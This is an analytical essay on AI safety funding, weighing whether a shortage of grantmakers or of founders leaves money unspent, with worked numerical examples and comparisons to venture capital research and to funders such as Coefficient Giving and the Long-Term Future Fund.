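Coefficient might be right to wait for a strong grantmaker rather than hire a weaker one, because money it doesn't spend this year can still be spent later. Suppose a strong grantmaker can do 30 units of good with $30 million now, and a year's delay reduces that by 20%, to 24 units. A weaker candidate whose grants are 10% less effective would do 27 units of good now, so Coefficient should hire them. If their grants were 30% less effective, they would do 21, and Coefficient should wait. Since its leaders think powerful AI may be only a few years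 away, they should treat delay as very harmful. That is a reason to accept somewhat weaker candidates, unless they would take up too much of a manager's time or make harmful grants.

The 1,500 applications show that many people want the job, but they are very weak evidence of how many could do it. Muehlhauser pointed to four people on his team who were hired during or soon after university and quickly directed a lot of money, though one reader noted that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford.

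### Investigating less thoroughly

A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't lower its standard of investigation to get through more grants. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, funders had been doing that over the past year. Coefficient's investigations were shorter in 2026, which supports his claim.

How far they should go depends on how much damage a bad grant does. Take again the funder with 2,000 hours and 400 applications, 100 of them good, which finds 12.5 good projects on average at 40 hours each. At 20 hours each it can investigate 100 applications, of which 25 are good and 75 are not. Suppose these quicker investigations reach the right answer 80% of the time. The funder then supports 20 of the good projects, but also 15 of the others:

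25 × 0.8 = 20 and 75 × 0.2 = 15.

If the 15 bad projects only waste money that would otherwise have sat in an account, the quicker method is better. If each does half as much harm as a good project does good, the net result is 20 − 7.5 = 12.5, the same as before. If they do more harm than that, the funder should go back to 40 hours.

The harm is probably well below that level for most small research grants, but it could be far above it for a grant that helps an AI company or starts a political campaign. One commenter cited Coefficient's early support for OpenAI, which looks bad in hindsight to many people in the field, as a reason for care. Investigating quickly by default, and slowing down for the few kinds of project that could backfire, would therefore make sense.

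### Who the grantmakers are

Oliver Habryka told Chen that he doesn't believe in professional grantmakers, because people who only make grants don't experience the work they are judging. He would rather have people who do that work spend part of their time on grants, and he thinks Coefficient was better when many of its grantmakers also published their own ideas. Chen mostly agreed, which is why he likes regranting, where people with other jobs get a budget to spend on good projects they come across.

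Full-time grantmakers get broader experience. Alex Lawsen of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that a board member sees the inside of one organisation, while a grantmaker might see ten. Habryka himself has said that part-timers take as long to vet for good judgement as full-time employees, provide perhaps a quarter as much work, and tend to leave sooner.

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-timers, usually including some who worked in AI safety, and they could judge early-stage technical projects that few other funders would look at. The fund was also sometimes very slow. Part-timers are probably best at assessing applications in their own specialty. It would be much harder for someone working ten hours a week to find a founder and help them set up an organisation.

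Even so, part-time work could bring in people funders can't otherwise get. A critic of Coefficient sent it a list of about ten people he thought would make good grantmakers. Many didn't want to give up research but were interested in regranting.

Another complaint is that grantmakers favour what they know. The former director of the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that closed, counted four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams. He also found nobody on the staff of five large funders who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He thinks such teams are more comfortable funding research, and that their informal methods do nothing to correct that preference. He previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where every application was scored against published criteria. He would like AI safety funders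 to do the same, but be able to overrule the scores if they explain why.

His count doesn't show that the grantmakers chose badly. He had a stake in the matter, since funders had refused his own group, and the law also steers foundations away from advocacy. But a critic with quite different priorities has made a similar complaint about Coefficient, and thought that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to recognise useful work on the hardest parts of alignment. If either critic is right, hiring more people like the present staff would leave the same projects unfunded, so whom a funder hires matters more than how many people it hires.

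### Plenty of money, few strong proposals

Aaron Scher found it odd that grantmaking organisations always seem to think it is a good time to hire grantmakers. In July 2026 he set out four possible situations and asked what purpose grantmakers would serve in each.

| | Little money | Lots of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | A. Grantmakers decide who gets the money. They matter, but the field may not need many. | B. A low bar would be fine, so a few grantmakers could manage, though more would help to avoid harmful grants. |
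| **Few strong applicants** | C. Grantmakers should do direct work themselves, or raise money. | D. It isn't obvious what grantmakers should do. Perhaps funders should stop hiring and their staff should switch to direct work. |

Scher thought D was closest to the truth. Coefficient's answer to D is active grantmaking, so for him the value of another grantmaker depends mainly on whether active grantmaking works. He expected it to be very hard, because most attempts to build up the field are, and he had seen no evidence to make him confident in it. He wondered whether the money would do more good in ordinary training and recruitment programmes.

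Chen also thinks founders are needed most. Young people often tell him that a lot of money is coming and that they want to help direct it. He tells them to start something that could use the money, because when funding is plentiful, the scarce things are "orgs, projects, people, and good ideas". He runs an incubator for founders and admitted that he was partly promoting his own business.

The view that founders are the limit predates the current increase in funding. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) argued that the field was wasting people. He had just started Apollo Research, and its first hiring round had attracted far more good candidates than it could take. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them, though he said he had no solid method for this estimate. The lower figure counted those who could be useful within a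 month, and the higher one those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

Existing organisations could not grow fast enough to employ them all, so somebody had to start new ones. But few people had both the technical knowledge and the skills to build an organisation. Many others were "lurking", as he put it, willing to join quickly if someone else took charge. He also suspected that funders were waiting for good proposals while possible founders, seeing that money was tight, hesitated to make any. He suggested that funders advertise a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for groups of up to five, to cover salaries, computing and other costs for about a year.

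His argument also explains how organizations in the same field can turn away hundreds of capable applicants and still complain of a shortage of people. One founder can create jobs for ten others, so a small shortage of founders can leave many good researchers without a job.

### Can grantmakers find founders?

Muehlhauser agrees that founders are scarce, but he thinks grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time looking. If he is right, a funder can make up for the shortage of founders by adding grantmaker time, and the important number is how many hours that takes.

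Suppose 30 good projects apply and each takes 40 hours to investigate. Grantmakers spend whatever time is left on active projects, each of which takes *h* hours in total. With 2,000 hours, they spend 1,200 on the applications and create 800 ÷ *h* new projects. Another grantmaker, with 1,600 hours, would add 1,600 ÷ *h*. Another founder who applied without any prompting would add one project but take up 40 hours of investigation, a net gain of 1 − 40 ÷ *h*. The two are equal when

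1,600 ÷ *h* = 1 − 40 ÷ *h*, so *h* = 1,640.

So someone who could do either job well would add more projects as a grantmaker than as a founder if creating a good project takes a grantmaker less than about a year of work. If it takes 400 hours, they would add four projects as a grantmaker and 0.9 as a founder. If it takes more than a year, they should found something. The calculation slightly overstates what the grantmaker adds, since it assumes that the recruited founders weren't already doing something just as good. Buhl, who has worked in incubation, thinks it is usually better to found one thing yourself than to get other people to found two. It is hard to pass on a vision, and most people with enough talent are already busy.

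Nobody has published an estimate of *h*, only examples. Mendel describes how Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to pay for the computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and, after several conversations, gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to start something ambitious. They founded Theorem, which uses mathematical proofs to check software, and then raised money from investors at one of the highest valuations in their start-up programme. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

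Hazell had a smaller success with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. He suggested that it run a fellowship in practical policy skills and recommended the grant to pay for it. The group had already considered the idea, but his offer persuaded it to go ahead.

These stories show that active grantmaking can work, but grantmakers chose them and haven't said how many similar attempts failed or how long those took. Both stories also began with capable people whom the grantmaker already knew or who had asked for money. Muehlhauser says much of his team's success has come from founders outside its immediate network, which would be stronger evidence if Coefficient described the cases.

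### Separating the design of a project from running it

Kim thinks applicants and grantmakers are both expected to do too much. Someone has to work out what the field needs, turn that into a plan, and find a person to carry it out. In passive grantmaking, applicants have to do all of this, although the people who best understand what is missing often have important jobs they don't want to leave. In active grantmaking, grantmakers who are already short of time do the first two tasks, and whether they find someone to run the project depends on whom they happen to know. Kim would have funders publish detailed plans and invite people to apply to run them, so that funders only have to judge whether an applicant can do the job.

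The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, already does something close to this with its Launch Sequence, a collection of projects meant to prepare the world for advanced AI. Anyone can submit a pitch of 200 to 400 words, even if they don't want to lead the project. If IFP likes the pitch, its staff help the author turn it into a full plan over 8 to 14 weeks. IFP pays the author $10,000 when it publishes the plan, then looks for funders and someone to lead the project. A person who only has an idea gets $1,000 if IFP develops it with another author. IFP also keeps a database of people who want to start or join a project but have no idea of their own.

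IFP's first collection, published in 2025, gives a rare look at a whole batch of proposals rather than a few chosen successes. By January 2026 IFP could point to progress on about nine of the 16. One had inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation, and another had led to a philanthropic fund that will buy technical documents from biotech companies. For about five of the nine, the authors were continuing the work at established organisations such as RAND and the US defence research agency DARPA. Only one author was described as exploring whether to found a new nonprofit.

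In the first few months, the plans seem to have been good at attracting money and policymakers but less good at producing founders. Many of them also concerned science in general, where the supply of leaders may be different.

Some of Kim's readers doubted that the tasks should be separated. One thought people usually carry out a project better when it was their own idea, though he admitted that Ambitious Impact, which trains charity founders and gives them ideas to work on, seems to do well. Another said that judging whether a person will succeed is much harder than judging their past work, in which case Kim has removed the easier half of the grantmaker's task. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient replied that grantmakers already develop strategies for the field, and that making grants is a good way to test a strategy.

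Habryka is sceptical for a related reason. He has advised about two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they had never produced anything valuable in the field where they hoped to guide others. He made an exception for Chen, who has built the kind of software projects that his own incubator supports.

### Telling the two shortages apart

Both shortages leave money unspent, so the unspent money can't tell us which one we have. These observations could.

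| Observation | If grantmakers are scarce | If founders are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody later investigates the proposals that funders had no time for | Many turn out to be above the bar | Few do |
| A funder hires someone only to assess applications | It makes more grants of similar quality | It makes few extra grants, or weaker ones |
| A funder opens a new call for proposals | Good proposals arrive faster than staff can handle them | Many proposals arrive, but few are good |
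| Other funders get copies of every application | Some make grants the first funder had no time for | They turn down most of the same applications |

Hazell's account of the queue and the growth of Coefficient's technical team both suggest a shortage of grantmakers, but the closing of the request for proposals suggests a shortage of founders. Muehlhauser's team decided that an hour spent looking for founders was worth more than an hour spent on applications, even though it would move less money. The applications therefore probably didn't include many excellent projects.

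Perhaps the queue held a fair number of ordinary good projects that grantmakers could have funded with more time, while the projects the team wanted most had no founders. Coefficient's larger grants to organisations it already supports are consistent with a shortage of either grantmakers' time or founders, since they save time and need no new founders.

The first test in the table would be the most useful, and a funder could run it on its own. Investigating 20 neglected proposals at 40 hours each would take 800 hours, about half of a grantmaker's year. That is a lot of time for a funder that is short of staff, but a small commitment compared with hiring ten people on a mistaken theory.

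The coordination view overlaps heavily with the grantmaker view, because funders who stop repeating each other's investigations free up grantmakers' time. The three funders in the earlier example saved 800 hours by dividing a shared list, which equals half a year's work for one full-time grantmaker.

A shared list of applications helps much less if founders are the limit, because it only tells more funders about the same few good projects. It is then more useful to know who would leave their job to start something, who would join them, and what a funder would definitely pay for. Hobbhahn's stand-off was a coordination problem of this kind. Funders can help end such a stand-off by saying in advance what they want to support. Coefficient Giving did this in 2026 with its first public call for founders, though it expected many of its best leads to come from talent scouts, referrals and personal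 contacts.

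## The comparison with venture capital

Venture capital is money that investors give to young companies in return for shares. Like AI safety funders, venture investors have to pick a few projects from many, often run by people with no track record, before there is much evidence that any will work. AI safety funders have borrowed a lot of vocabulary from venture capital, including seed grants, scouts and pitch days. The comparison seems to support the view that poor coordination keeps worthwhile projects unfunded, because venture investors routinely refer companies to each other, and some of those companies had no well-known backers a year earlier.

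### How a start-up gets its money

A start-up usually raises money in stages. Its first outside money often comes from angels, individuals who invest their own savings, or from scouts, who place small sums on behalf of a larger fund. If the company makes progress, it sells more shares in a seed round and then in several larger rounds. In each round a lead investor agrees the price and terms with the founders and does most of the investigation. Other investors can then join, which is called syndication.

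Suppose an angel pays $100,000 for 5% of a company, valuing it at $2 million. A year later a venture firm pays $2 million for 20%, so the company is now worth $10 million. The new shares dilute the angel's stake to 4%, which is worth $400,000. If the angel introduced the firm to the company, the introduction has made the angel $300,000 on paper. Other investors also learn from the price, because somebody who looked closely at the company has bet $2 million on it.

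Venture firms mostly invest money from outside investors called limited partners, such as pension funds and universities. A fund typically lasts ten years, and the firm collects its share of the profits only when it pays the limited partners back. The limited partners can then decide whether to invest in the firm's next fund.

### Where the companies come from

For *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016, and later interviewed 29 in more depth. The firms managed 63% of the money in US venture capital, though successful investors were probably more likely to answer. The investors gave these sources for the deals they had closed in the year before the survey.

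| Source of the deal | Share of deals |
|---|---|
| The investor's professional network | 31% |
| The investor's own search | 28% |
| Another investor | 20% |
| The company's managers, who approached the firm | 10% |
| A company the firm had already funded | 8% |
| Quantitative analysis of data | 2% |

For each company it funds, the average venture capital firm considers 101, meets the managers of 28, discusses 10 among its partners, investigates about 5 in detail and makes 1.7 offers. A typical firm closes about four deals a year. It spends 118 hours investigating each deal and calls ten references, and the deal takes 83 days to close. Firms that back only young companies spend 81 hours investigating a deal and close it in 73 days.

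These figures make some complaints about AI safety funders look less serious. grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applicants in its first round, or about one in 18. Venture firms usually fund a smaller share of the companies they consider, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that something has gone wrong. AI safety funders aren't always slower, either. Coefficient promises decisions on its open calls within three months, about as long as an average venture deal takes to close.

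Venture firms also rely heavily on judgement. Among the firms that Gompers and colleagues surveyed, 44% said they often invested on gut feeling, and 47% said the team running the company was the most important factor. AI safety grantmakers do much the same when they rely on conversations and references.

### What investors gain by sharing deals

*Who You Know Matters* (Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu, 2004) explains why venture investors share deals. A firm that invites others into a promising deal expects invitations in return. It also gets a second opinion by asking whether another firm would invest. Finally, each firm tends to know particular industries and places, and sharing deals lets it invest outside them.

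They tested whether well-connected firms do better, using data on US venture firms from 1980 to 2003. Two firms had a tie if they had invested together in the same company during the previous five years. The simplest measure of a firm's position was the number of firms it had ties with, divided by the number of other firms in the network. Another measure gave more weight to ties with well-connected firms. If *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 when firms *i* and *j* have a tie and 0 when they don't, firm *i*'s score is

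*c*ᵢ = *a* × Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*c*ⱼ,

where *a* is a constant that makes the equations solvable. A firm's score is therefore proportional to the total score of its partners.

The outcome was the share of a fund's companies that later went public or were acquired, which averaged 34.2%. Firms that were one standard deviation better connected had a share about two percentage points higher. When a company's lead investor was better connected by the same amount, the company's chance of surviving the first round to raise more money or be sold successfully rose from 66.8% to 72.4%, and the effect was larger in later rounds. In a separate network of California firms, the gain in successful sales was about five points. *Whom You Know Matters* (2007), the journal version, reports the same pattern.

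Hochberg and colleagues measured connections before the fund invested and accounted for the firms' experience, so the result is unlikely to mean only that success brings connections. But it is weaker support for sharing than it seems, because a well-connected firm may do better by getting into good companies that would have found money anyway. In that case, its connections help it beat other investors but don't increase the number of good companies funded. A comparison of individual firms can't show whether a field supports more good projects when all its funders are better connected, which is what matters for AI safety.

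### The AI safety versions

Regrantors are the field's nearest equivalent to angels and scouts, and people often describe them that way. Asparouhova (2023) treats "scouts" and "regrantors" as two names for the same job in early-stage science funding. The 40 or so people who approve SFF's Speculation Grants also resemble angels. According to Manifund, each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

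Some organisations now help new projects start and connect them with other funders. BlueDot's Seed Grants pay $20,000 to $200,000 for a new project's first 6 to 12 months, and BlueDot offers to introduce recipients to Coefficient and Longview. The two researchers with the $150,000 plan might start with a Seed Grant. Catalyze Impact took eleven new organisations through an incubation programme in London in the winter of 2024–25, and donors in its network gave several of them their first funding.

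Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched on 9 September 2026, covers the later stages. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant.

| Stage | Grant | Usual length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch an organisation and expand it |
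| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not stated | Start something large with exceptional founders, or expand an organisation with a strong record |

Founders can apply for their next grant before the current one ends. If an idea is going well after three months, Coefficient Giving wants them to apply for seed money. Promising applicants send a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, though some skip the proposal. Coefficient Giving is also recruiting talent scouts and paying a bounty to people who refer successful founders.

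The field has grantmaking.ai as a source of information. Its launch post, *We're building grantmaking.ai*, calls it "Crunchbase for AI safety", after a commercial database of start-ups and their investors. Crunchbase lists how much money investors have bet on a company's success in the hope of making a profit. A grantmaking.ai profile can list reviews and endorsements, but the reviewers usually have nothing to lose if they are wrong.

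AI safety now has funding for successive stages of a project, from a few thousand dollars to $200 million, but one donor, Coefficient, pays for much of it. A start-up often has a new lead investor in each round, who assesses the company afresh. Coefficient, by contrast, runs all three stages of Tailwind and helps pay for BlueDot's grants. If its grantmakers underrate some kind of work, the same mistake could stop a project at several stages. A regrantor with independent money can get such a project started, but then has few other funders to refer it to.

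No funder acts quite like a lead investor either. Other donors pay attention to what Coefficient funds, but Coefficient doesn't set terms on which they can join. SFF and Lightcone Commons come closer to syndication, because their software divides the cost of a project among several donors.

### Donors who choose between funds

The field also lacks anything much like limited partners. Austin Chen told Habryka that an ideal system might have donors back competing funds that each choose their own projects. The donors would periodically review the funds' performance, or the charities they had picked, and decide which funds to keep supporting. He thought SFF's process was already fairly similar, because its donors choose which evaluators to follow.

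Coefficient Giving is trying to create funds like these in global health. Its *Request for Proposals* for "Launchpad Funds" offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop a new fund, and $10 million to more than $50 million to launch or expand one. Coefficient plans to make at least ten of the smaller grants and three of the larger ones. It expects many recipients of the smaller grants to discover problems with their plans, and thinks some of them should then stop. It hopes the funds that continue will each attract at least $100 million from other donors.

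This is easier in global health because donors can roughly count the results. Coefficient Giving would expect a $100 million fund to save a million years of healthy life, and a donor could check after a few years whether the fund seemed on course. An AI safety fund has no comparable number, and funders who expect powerful AI within a few years can't wait ten years to see how a fund turned out.

Some funds close, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, but not necessarily because they performed badly. A fund that made poor grants could continue for years if its donors liked the people running it.

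### What changes without a profit

An angel investor can make many times the original investment by finding a good company early, but a regrantor who finds a good project gains only some reputation, and has no financial reason to spend weeks introducing it to larger funders. Tailwind's bounty provides part of this missing incentive, but it presumably pays out when a founder gets a grant, long before anyone knows whether the new organisation has helped.

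Lightcone Commons has a more interesting substitute. It gives "direct grantors" a budget for immediate grants and, according to Manifund, reimburses them from the first money that the next round allocates to the same project. A direct grantor who picks well can therefore use the same money again, but can never get back more than they spent. Suppose one $50,000 project has a 90% chance of winning over the next round's evaluators, while an odder one has a 20% chance. The first will cost the grantor's budget $5,000 on average and the second $40,000. A venture investor might still choose the odder one because it could return 50 times the investment. A direct grantor has a reason to back whatever the evaluators will probably like, even though odd projects most need a first backer.

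Lightcone's evaluators also get a 2% fee on top of the grants. The fee pays for their time, but they earn it whether or not the projects succeed, whereas a venture firm's share of the profits depends on success.

Donors also have a reason to wait for each other, because if somebody else pays for a project, they can spend their money on something else. The profit motive largely removes this waiting game among venture firms, since an investor who hesitates may lose a good company and the profits from it. Venture firms make 1.7 offers for each deal they close, partly because other firms make rival offers to the same companies.

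### Stages only help if they teach something

Funding projects in stages can save a lot of money, but only if the first stage helps show which ones are good. Suppose there are 100 untested projects, 20 of them good, and nobody can tell which. Fully funding a project costs $2 million. A funder could fully fund all 100, or it could first give each one $200,000 for a trial and then fully fund those that looked good. The table shows how the result depends on the accuracy of the trials.

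| Method | Good projects fully funded | Total cost | Cost per good project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | 20 | $200m | $10m |
| Trials right 90% of the time | 18 | $72m | $4m |
| Trials right 75% of the time | 15 | $90m | $6m |
| Trials right 60% of the time | 12 | $108m | $9m |
| Trials right 50% of the time | 10 | $120m | $12m |

If the trials are right 90% of the time, for example, the funder then supports 18 good projects and 8 bad ones. It pays $20 million for the trials and $52 million for the 26 full grants. If the trials are no more accurate than a coin toss, the funder would do better to skip them.

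A start-up's early results are quite informative because they show whether it is finding customers. Even so, venture investors told Gompers and colleagues that only 28% of their companies met projections. An AI safety project's early results are less informative. After a year, a funder can see whether the founders hired good people and did what they had planned, but probably not whether the work made a catastrophe less likely. Coefficient Giving warns founders that they will spend years working toward an outcome that is "nearly impossible to measure", and that even a company's revenue may not track the good it does.

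How reliable a trial grant is probably depends on the type of work. A group that builds software for testing AI models can show within months whether anybody uses it, so a trial might be right at least 75% of the time. For theoretical research that may matter in five years, or a campaign whose effect on a law nobody can isolate, a trial could be right only about 50% of the time. In those cases, small first grants would mainly show whether the founders can run an organisation.

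Funders who can't measure success may rely on what they can measure. Halcyon Futures, which incubates and funds new organisations, reports that it has launched 30, which have raised $500 million in later funding. In venture capital, later funding is a reasonable sign of progress because the new investors lose money if they are wrong. In AI safety, it mostly shows that other donors were persuaded, and many new organisations ask the same few donors.

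### The cost of harm

A venture investor can lose no more than the original investment, and a few big successes can pay for many failures. Firms in the survey by Gompers and colleagues said that 9% of their past investments had returned more than ten times the money invested, while 24% had lost money. These payoffs make it sensible to back strange companies with a small chance of enormous success.

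A charitable project can do much more damage than the loss of the grant. Take one that costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of doing $20 million of good, a 30% chance of doing $5 million of harm, and otherwise no effect. A funder who treats every bad outcome as a zero, as an investor would, expects 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million of good and pays for it. Counting the harm, the expected value is

0.1 × $20 million − 0.3 × $5 million = $0.5 million,

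which is less than the grant. The people who suffer the other $1.5 million of expected harm have no way to send the funder a bill.

Angels may be especially bad at avoiding harmful projects. If 40 people can each approve grants alone, a harmful project can get funded when only the most enthusiastic of them supports it. One of the people building grantmaking.ai admitted that low-quality reviews could make harmful projects more likely to get money, though he thought the team could manage the risk. SFF consulted outside organisations about its most disputed grants partly because funders lack the restraint that financial losses would provide, and the trouble it had shows how hard it is for a committee to replace that restraint.

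### Does venture capital find the good companies?

Founders without connections have a hard time raising venture capital too, since only 10% of deals begin with a founder approaching a firm. AI safety is in some ways more open to people without connections, because several of its smaller funders take applications from anyone. The 10% figure could also mean that founders who write to firms without an introduction have weaker companies on average. Gompers and colleagues didn't ask how many of the rejected companies came from each source, so their survey can't separate the two explanations.

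Networks that help their members can keep others out. In *Networking as a Barrier to Entry* (2009), Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu found that outside venture firms were less likely to enter local markets where existing investors had close ties. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of those ties reduced entry by about a third. New firms could overcome this if they already knew some of the local investors. With fewer competitors, established investors could bargain harder with founders. A rich newcomer to AI safety might face a similar barrier, since a few funders who know each other hold most of the knowledge about applicants. However, these funders have no profits to protect, and many of them look for new donors.

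Investors also follow fashion. Some of those interviewed by Gompers and colleagues looked for "hot" sectors because they thought their own investors paid them to do so, while others deliberately avoided them or ignored them. Over 90% of the investors surveyed thought that private companies valued at more than $1 billion were overvalued, and those who had invested in such companies were as likely to think so as those who had not.

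Outside investors may not be very good at telling skilled venture firms from lucky ones, even when they can look at profits. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) tracks US venture investments made from 1961 to 2008, with results up to 2016. About 20% of the investments were in companies that went public. Venture firms with one more such success among their first ten investments had a later success rate about 1.6 percentage points higher, or 8% of the average rate.

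About half of this advantage disappeared in comparisons of investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage. Early success came largely from investing in the right place at the right time, and the firms that had it were no better than others at choosing promising new areas later. Yet founders and other investors seem to have taken early success as a sign of ability. Successful firms got invited into larger deals and could wait for later rounds, when companies are easier to judge. The advantage also faded over time.

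None of these studies identifies particular good companies that nobody funded. Researchers can follow companies that got money much more easily than those that gave up, and unfunded AI safety projects are hard to study for the same reason. The studies show that connections and luck affect who gets to invest in what, so venture capital probably misses some good companies. It also isn't meant to fund every worthwhile business, and fewer than one US company in 400 ever receives it.

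### What AI safety funders could copy

The clearest lesson is about labour. The average firm in the survey by Gompers and colleagues had five senior investors and a current fund of $286 million. If it invests the fund over five years, each senior investor handles about

$286 million ÷ 5 years ÷ 5 people = $11 million a year.

The earlier estimate for AI safety was about $31 million per grantmaker. To match the venture firms' ratio, the thirteen funders in Manifund's table would need about 160 grantmakers for the $1.85 billion they expect to give in 2026, compared with Hazell's figure of 30 to 60. The comparison is rough, because venture firms can invest from more than one fund at once and renewing a large grant takes less work than finding a new company. But it supports the view that grantmakers are scarce. Venture firms get money to new companies partly by using profits to pay many people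 to look for them.

Venture investors also spend their time differently from AI safety funders. They work about 55 hours a week, including 22 hours meeting people and looking for deals and 18 helping companies they have already funded. They introduce 72% of their companies to other investors. AI safety funders could do the same without any profits, and BlueDot has made a start by making introductions. A regrantor's job could include finding the next funder for each successful project and sending that funder the notes from the first investigation, and a large funder could set aside time to read them.

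Donors could also adopt Chen's idea in a limited form. A fund that backed safety tests for AI models in 2023 may look skilled in 2026 because the whole area grew, just as a venture firm can look skilled because it picked the right industry. Donors should therefore compare the fund with others that funded similar work in the same year, as Nanda and colleagues did with venture firms. They would need each fund to record what it expected from a grant at the time it was made. Few venture firms study their own records this carefully, since only 11% of those surveyed analysed their past investments quantitatively.

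Some safety projects, such as companies that sell security tools or software for checking AI models, can raise venture capital, as Theorem did. Chen likes for-profit projects partly because customers give them feedback that many charities never get. Coefficient Giving will fund some of these projects if they are public-benefit corporations, which are companies with a stated social purpose. With the founders' permission, it can pass others on to investors who care about safety. Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in AI and biosecurity companies by the end of 2027, according to the Against Malaria Foundation, which receives the shares.

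But Coefficient Giving designed Tailwind for founders pursuing "social good that the markets won't provide on their own". A public scorecard of AI companies or advice to a government has no obvious customer who would pay its full value, and independent auditors lose credibility if they depend too heavily on the companies they audit. Projects like these will still need donors, who must judge their value without a market price.

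## Whether the unfunded projects are worth funding

All these explanations apply only if good projects go unfunded. If nearly all unfunded projects are weak, funders are right to refuse them, and only better proposals would help.

### What open rounds can show

The Alignment Project, the British government's alignment research fund, accepted about 7.5% of applicants in its first round. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes over 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, or 59% of the shortlist.

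AISI's *How to apply* gave a deadline of 10 September 2025 and scheduled the first-stage results for 17 September, so staff had about a week to reject some 700 proposals. That is probably long enough to remove irrelevant ones, but staff could easily have rejected good ideas that were poorly explained. The 41 proposals rejected at the second stage are more likely to be worth funding, since they had already passed one assessment. The fund grew from about £15 million at its launch to £27 million, but AISI doesn't explain whether it stopped at 60 grants because it ran short of money or of good proposals. It promised another round for the summer of 2026, then announced in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

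ACX Grants funded 42 of 654 applicants (6.4%) in 2025. It supports many causes, and only about five of the grants it described concerned AI safety or the behaviour of AI models. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for the refusals besides the lack of time to study ideas in depth. Some applicants had complicated conflicts of interest with the organisers, some didn't fit the programme's approach, and there wasn't enough money for others. A few were suffering from "LLM psychosis", delusions linked to chatbots. Scott Alexander, who runs the programme, wrote that many refused applicants had great ideas, but he didn't estimate how many.

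A funder's acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the projects it rejected were worth funding. Suppose a funder receives 800 applications and makes 60 grants, all to good projects, for an acceptance rate of 7.5%. If 80 of the applications were good, 20 of the 740 it rejected were good, or 3%. If 400 were good, it rejected 340 good ones, or 46% of its rejections.

The rate also depends on how easy it is to apply. The ACX form takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025), so people with a small chance of success lose little by trying. And a project that gets money from the fifth funder it asks still adds four refusals to the statistics.

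### Projects close to the line

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) accepted a far larger share of its applicants, 263 of 878 in the year to March 2023. Its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* gives the most detailed account of applicants a fund nearly accepted. Linch Zhang describes a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants 6 to 12 months' pay for independent research. The applicant's mentor might like the idea when the fund's managers do not. Zhang thought the median applicant of this kind would fall slightly below the fund's bar of 2.5 and just above its earlier bar of 2.0.

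The examples from November 2024, also fictionalised, look stronger. They include $60,000 for a published machine learning researcher to spend six months studying how models might deceive people, and $6,000 for an engineer to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. The Long-Term Future Fund didn't reveal which it had accepted, and one reader complained that it was impossible to tell.

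So some unfunded projects are probably about as good as some funded ones. That makes them worth funding only if the fund's weakest grants were worth making, which nobody has shown. These examples are also weak evidence about the many applicants who fell further below the bar.

### When another funder has already refused

A donor who hears about an attractive unfunded project should ask who has already looked at it. Zhang gave nine anonymised examples in *Select examples of adverse selection*, mostly of projects that the LTFF had refused. In one, a scientist told the fund that a supposedly new line of research was common in the field. Another applicant seemed to be proposing ordinary work on making AI more capable. Others had serious problems with honesty or competence, such as credible evidence of faked data. Perhaps the most common reason on the list was that an earlier grant to the same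 person had produced mediocre results.

Other funders or private donors later supported many of these projects. Some backers had assumed that the LTFF would approve the projects and wanted to pay sooner, but in several cases the LTFF had already rejected them.

How much a refusal should worry the next donor depends on how well funders judge projects. Suppose 30 of 100 applications are good and a funder judges each one correctly 80% of the time. It refuses 6 of the good ones and 56 of the other 70, so 6 ÷ 62, or about 10%, of the applications it refuses are good. The table adds a second funder who judges independently, and also shows the results if both are right only 60% of the time.

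| What funders have done | Chance the project is good if they are right 80% of the time | If they are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked at it | 30% | 30% |
| One has refused it | 10% | 22% |
| Two have refused it | 3% | 16% |

If funders judge well, most good unfunded projects will be ones they never examined. But if they judge badly, they will have rejected many good projects too, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

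In one case on Zhang's list, the LTFF was too cautious. It was still investigating mild concerns about an applicant when it learned that another funder had funded the applicant without doing the same checks. None of the concerns turned out to matter. In a comment on the post, one of the people behind Manifold, a prediction market site, recalled that two other programmes had turned it down before ACX Grants supported it. Manifold isn't an AI safety project, and people remember cases like this better than cases where a later funder wasted its money.

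Some projects that look unfunded have money from elsewhere. In FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, an AI forecaster examined 18 AI safety proposals that were open for donations in July 2026. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* notes that one researcher with $0 on grantmaking.ai had raised about $52,000 on Manifund. The research group Timaeus still had an open proposal from 2024, although it had merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Counting open proposals would therefore overestimate how many projects lack money.

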